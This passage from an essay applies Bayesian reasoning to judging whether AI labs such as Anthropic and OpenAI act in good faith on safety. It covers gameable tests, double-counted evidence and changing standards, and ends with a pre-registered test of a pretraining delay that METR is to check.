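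Once critics make a test well known, passing it is weaker evidence that a lab is sincere, but failing it is stronger evidence that the lab is not. Suppose a sincere lab would take some action unprompted with probability 0.4, and an insincere one with probability 0.1. If an observer starts out 50% confident that a lab is sincere, seeing it take the action raises that confidence to 80%, and seeing it decline lowers it to 40%. If public demand then raises the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.6, taking the action raises confidence only to about 57%, and refusing lowers it to 33%.

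A test of good faith can still do good when labs game it. Karnofsky described to 80,000 Hours how animal welfare campaigners asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to use only eggs from cage-free hens. If a company hesitated, ten protesters might arrive, and it would sign to avoid the bad publicity. Signing isn't evidence that the company cares about hens, but hens benefit whatever its motives if it keeps its word. Campaigners who want safer AI can use the same method on labs, as Karnofsky recommends, as long as they don't later cite the concessions as proof of good character.

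People who want evidence of motive can make their tests harder to game. They can ask for results that are hard to fake, such as a confirmed change in how a lab allocates its computing power, instead of a document or an appointment. They can also keep some tests secret, so that the lab can't perform for them, by giving a dated list to a journalist or a university to open a year later. The list also prevents critics from quietly dropping the tests that the lab passed.

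When an Anthropic safety team asked what the company should do differently, a reader on LessWrong suggested recording everything that happens there and committing irrevocably to publish the recordings after ten years. This commitment would have been especially hard to game, because an insincere lab would have much more to fear from it than a sincere one. An employee replied that courts could probably get the recordings sooner in a lawsuit. That gives even a sincere lab a good reason to refuse, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of bad faith.

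### Counting one decision several times

Karnofsky's 20 responsible actions could be very strong or rather weak evidence, depending on how independent they are. If each has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and all are independent, the combined ratio is about 38, which raises an observer's confidence from 50% to 97%. If the actions came from four independent decisions, and each decision has a ratio of 1.2 regardless of how many actions followed from it, the combined ratio is about 2.1, which raises confidence only to 67%.

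A publicity campaign makes the problem worse. Suppose a sincere lab decides separately on each of three safety measures and takes each with probability 0.8. An insincere lab either runs a safety campaign and takes all three, with probability 0.5, or takes none. Each measure on its own has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favor of sincerity, so an observer who starts at 50% and multiplies the three ratios would get 4.1 and end up about 80% confident that the lab is sincere. But the sincere lab takes all three with probability 0.8³, or 0.512, and the insincere lab does so with probability 0.5. The correct ratio for the three together is 1.02, which leaves the observer at about 51%.

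An observer can test whether two actions are independent by asking whether the lab would still have taken one if it had decided against the other. A joint announcement or approval by the same executive suggests that it wouldn't. Amodei's November 2026 essay listed seven voluntary measures. The training delay and the staff transfers probably came from the same decision to slow down, while the agreement with METR was made earlier and involved an outside party. It would be fairer to count the seven measures as two or three separate pieces of evidence.

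Critics can also count the same evidence more than once. The superalignment team's shortage of computing power and the departure of its leaders probably had largely the same cause, whereas OpenAI's harsh exit terms were older and affected staff throughout the company. The May 2024 reports therefore amount to roughly two pieces of evidence against OpenAI, regardless of how many articles appeared.

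### Raising the standard

Standards for labs have risen quickly. In 2024 Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to give outsiders access to models before release. By late 2026 critics complained that METR, which had six people working inside Anthropic, had no power over the company. Defenders may feel that nothing would satisfy these critics.

A higher standard is legitimate if the danger has grown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi gives an example of how to change a standard. Before the attack on Hugging Face, thezvi already wanted labs to move resources into safety work but would have opposed forcing them to slow down just for the sake of it. Because thezvi states both the old position and the event that prompted the rethink, readers can judge whether the event justifies a change.

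A critic's change of standard is legitimate if they would have raised it even if the lab had ignored the old one. A critic responding to a new danger would have, and will demand the same of every lab in a similar position, while a critic moving the goalposts raises the standard because a lab has met it, and usually only for that lab. The demand for access inside labs passes this test, because the Hugging Face attack gave critics a new reason for it and they make it of OpenAI as much as of Anthropic. Critics who make this demand should still acknowledge that Anthropic has met the 2024 request.

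A growing danger can also change what we can infer about a lab's motives from its actions. Suppose that in a quiet year a sincere lab would delay a model by two weeks with probability 0.3 and an insincere lab with probability 0.1. After a frightening incident, half of the sincere labs that would have delayed two weeks choose a much longer delay, so the sincere probability falls to 0.15. Public pressure raises the insincere probability to 0.2. The ratio of sincere to insincere probability drops from 3 to 0.75, so a two-week delay changes from evidence of sincerity to slight evidence against it. An observer should still judge delays made before the incident by what the lab knew at the time.

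The same question applies to labs when they change their standards. A lab that relaxes a safeguard because of new evidence about the risk should have been willing to do so even if the safeguard were no burden. If the lab only ever finds such evidence shortly before a safeguard becomes burdensome, it is probably relaxing the safeguard because of the burden.

### A test written in advance

Anthropic has decided to delay pretraining until January 2027, or later if its safety and security work falls behind, which gives each camp a chance to write down a test before the result is known.

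| Part of the test | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Anthropic starts pretraining only after finishing the safety and security work for which it delayed |
| What counts as the work | Its internal task list as it stood on 30 November 2026 |
| Deadline | A public report by 31 March 2027 |
| Who checks | METR, by comparing the list with completion records and the start date |
| Rival explanation | The chips or training methods weren't ready, or Anthropic chose tasks it would have finished by January anyway |

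The old task list matters because Anthropic could otherwise shorten the list to fit the schedule. METR can say whether Anthropic finished the tasks without revealing any of them. The probabilities below are rough judgements for a sincere lab and an insincere one, and the last column assumes an observer who starts at 50%.

| Result | If sincere | If insincere | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
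| Work finished, training starts in January | 0.40 | 0.25 | 62% |
| Work runs late, and training waits for it beyond January | 0.15 | 0.03 | 83% |
| Training starts with work unfinished | 0.10 | 0.30 | 25% |
| No report from METR by the deadline | 0.35 | 0.42 | 45% |

A further delay would be the best evidence of good faith, because Anthropic would be giving up more time for a reason that METR had confirmed. Finishing on schedule would be weaker evidence, because an insincere lab could have chosen easy tasks. The absence of a METR report would barely matter, since METR may have other priorities. But if METR said that Anthropic had refused to let it check, the observer should lower their estimate to well below 45%.

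Anyone who disagrees with these numbers should write down their own before the training starts, with each column of probabilities adding up to 1. Both sides would then have to revise their estimates in light of the result. With the figures above, a sceptic who starts at 10% should rise to about 36% if Anthropic waits beyond January for unfinished work, and a supporter who starts at 90% should fall to 75% if it doesn't.
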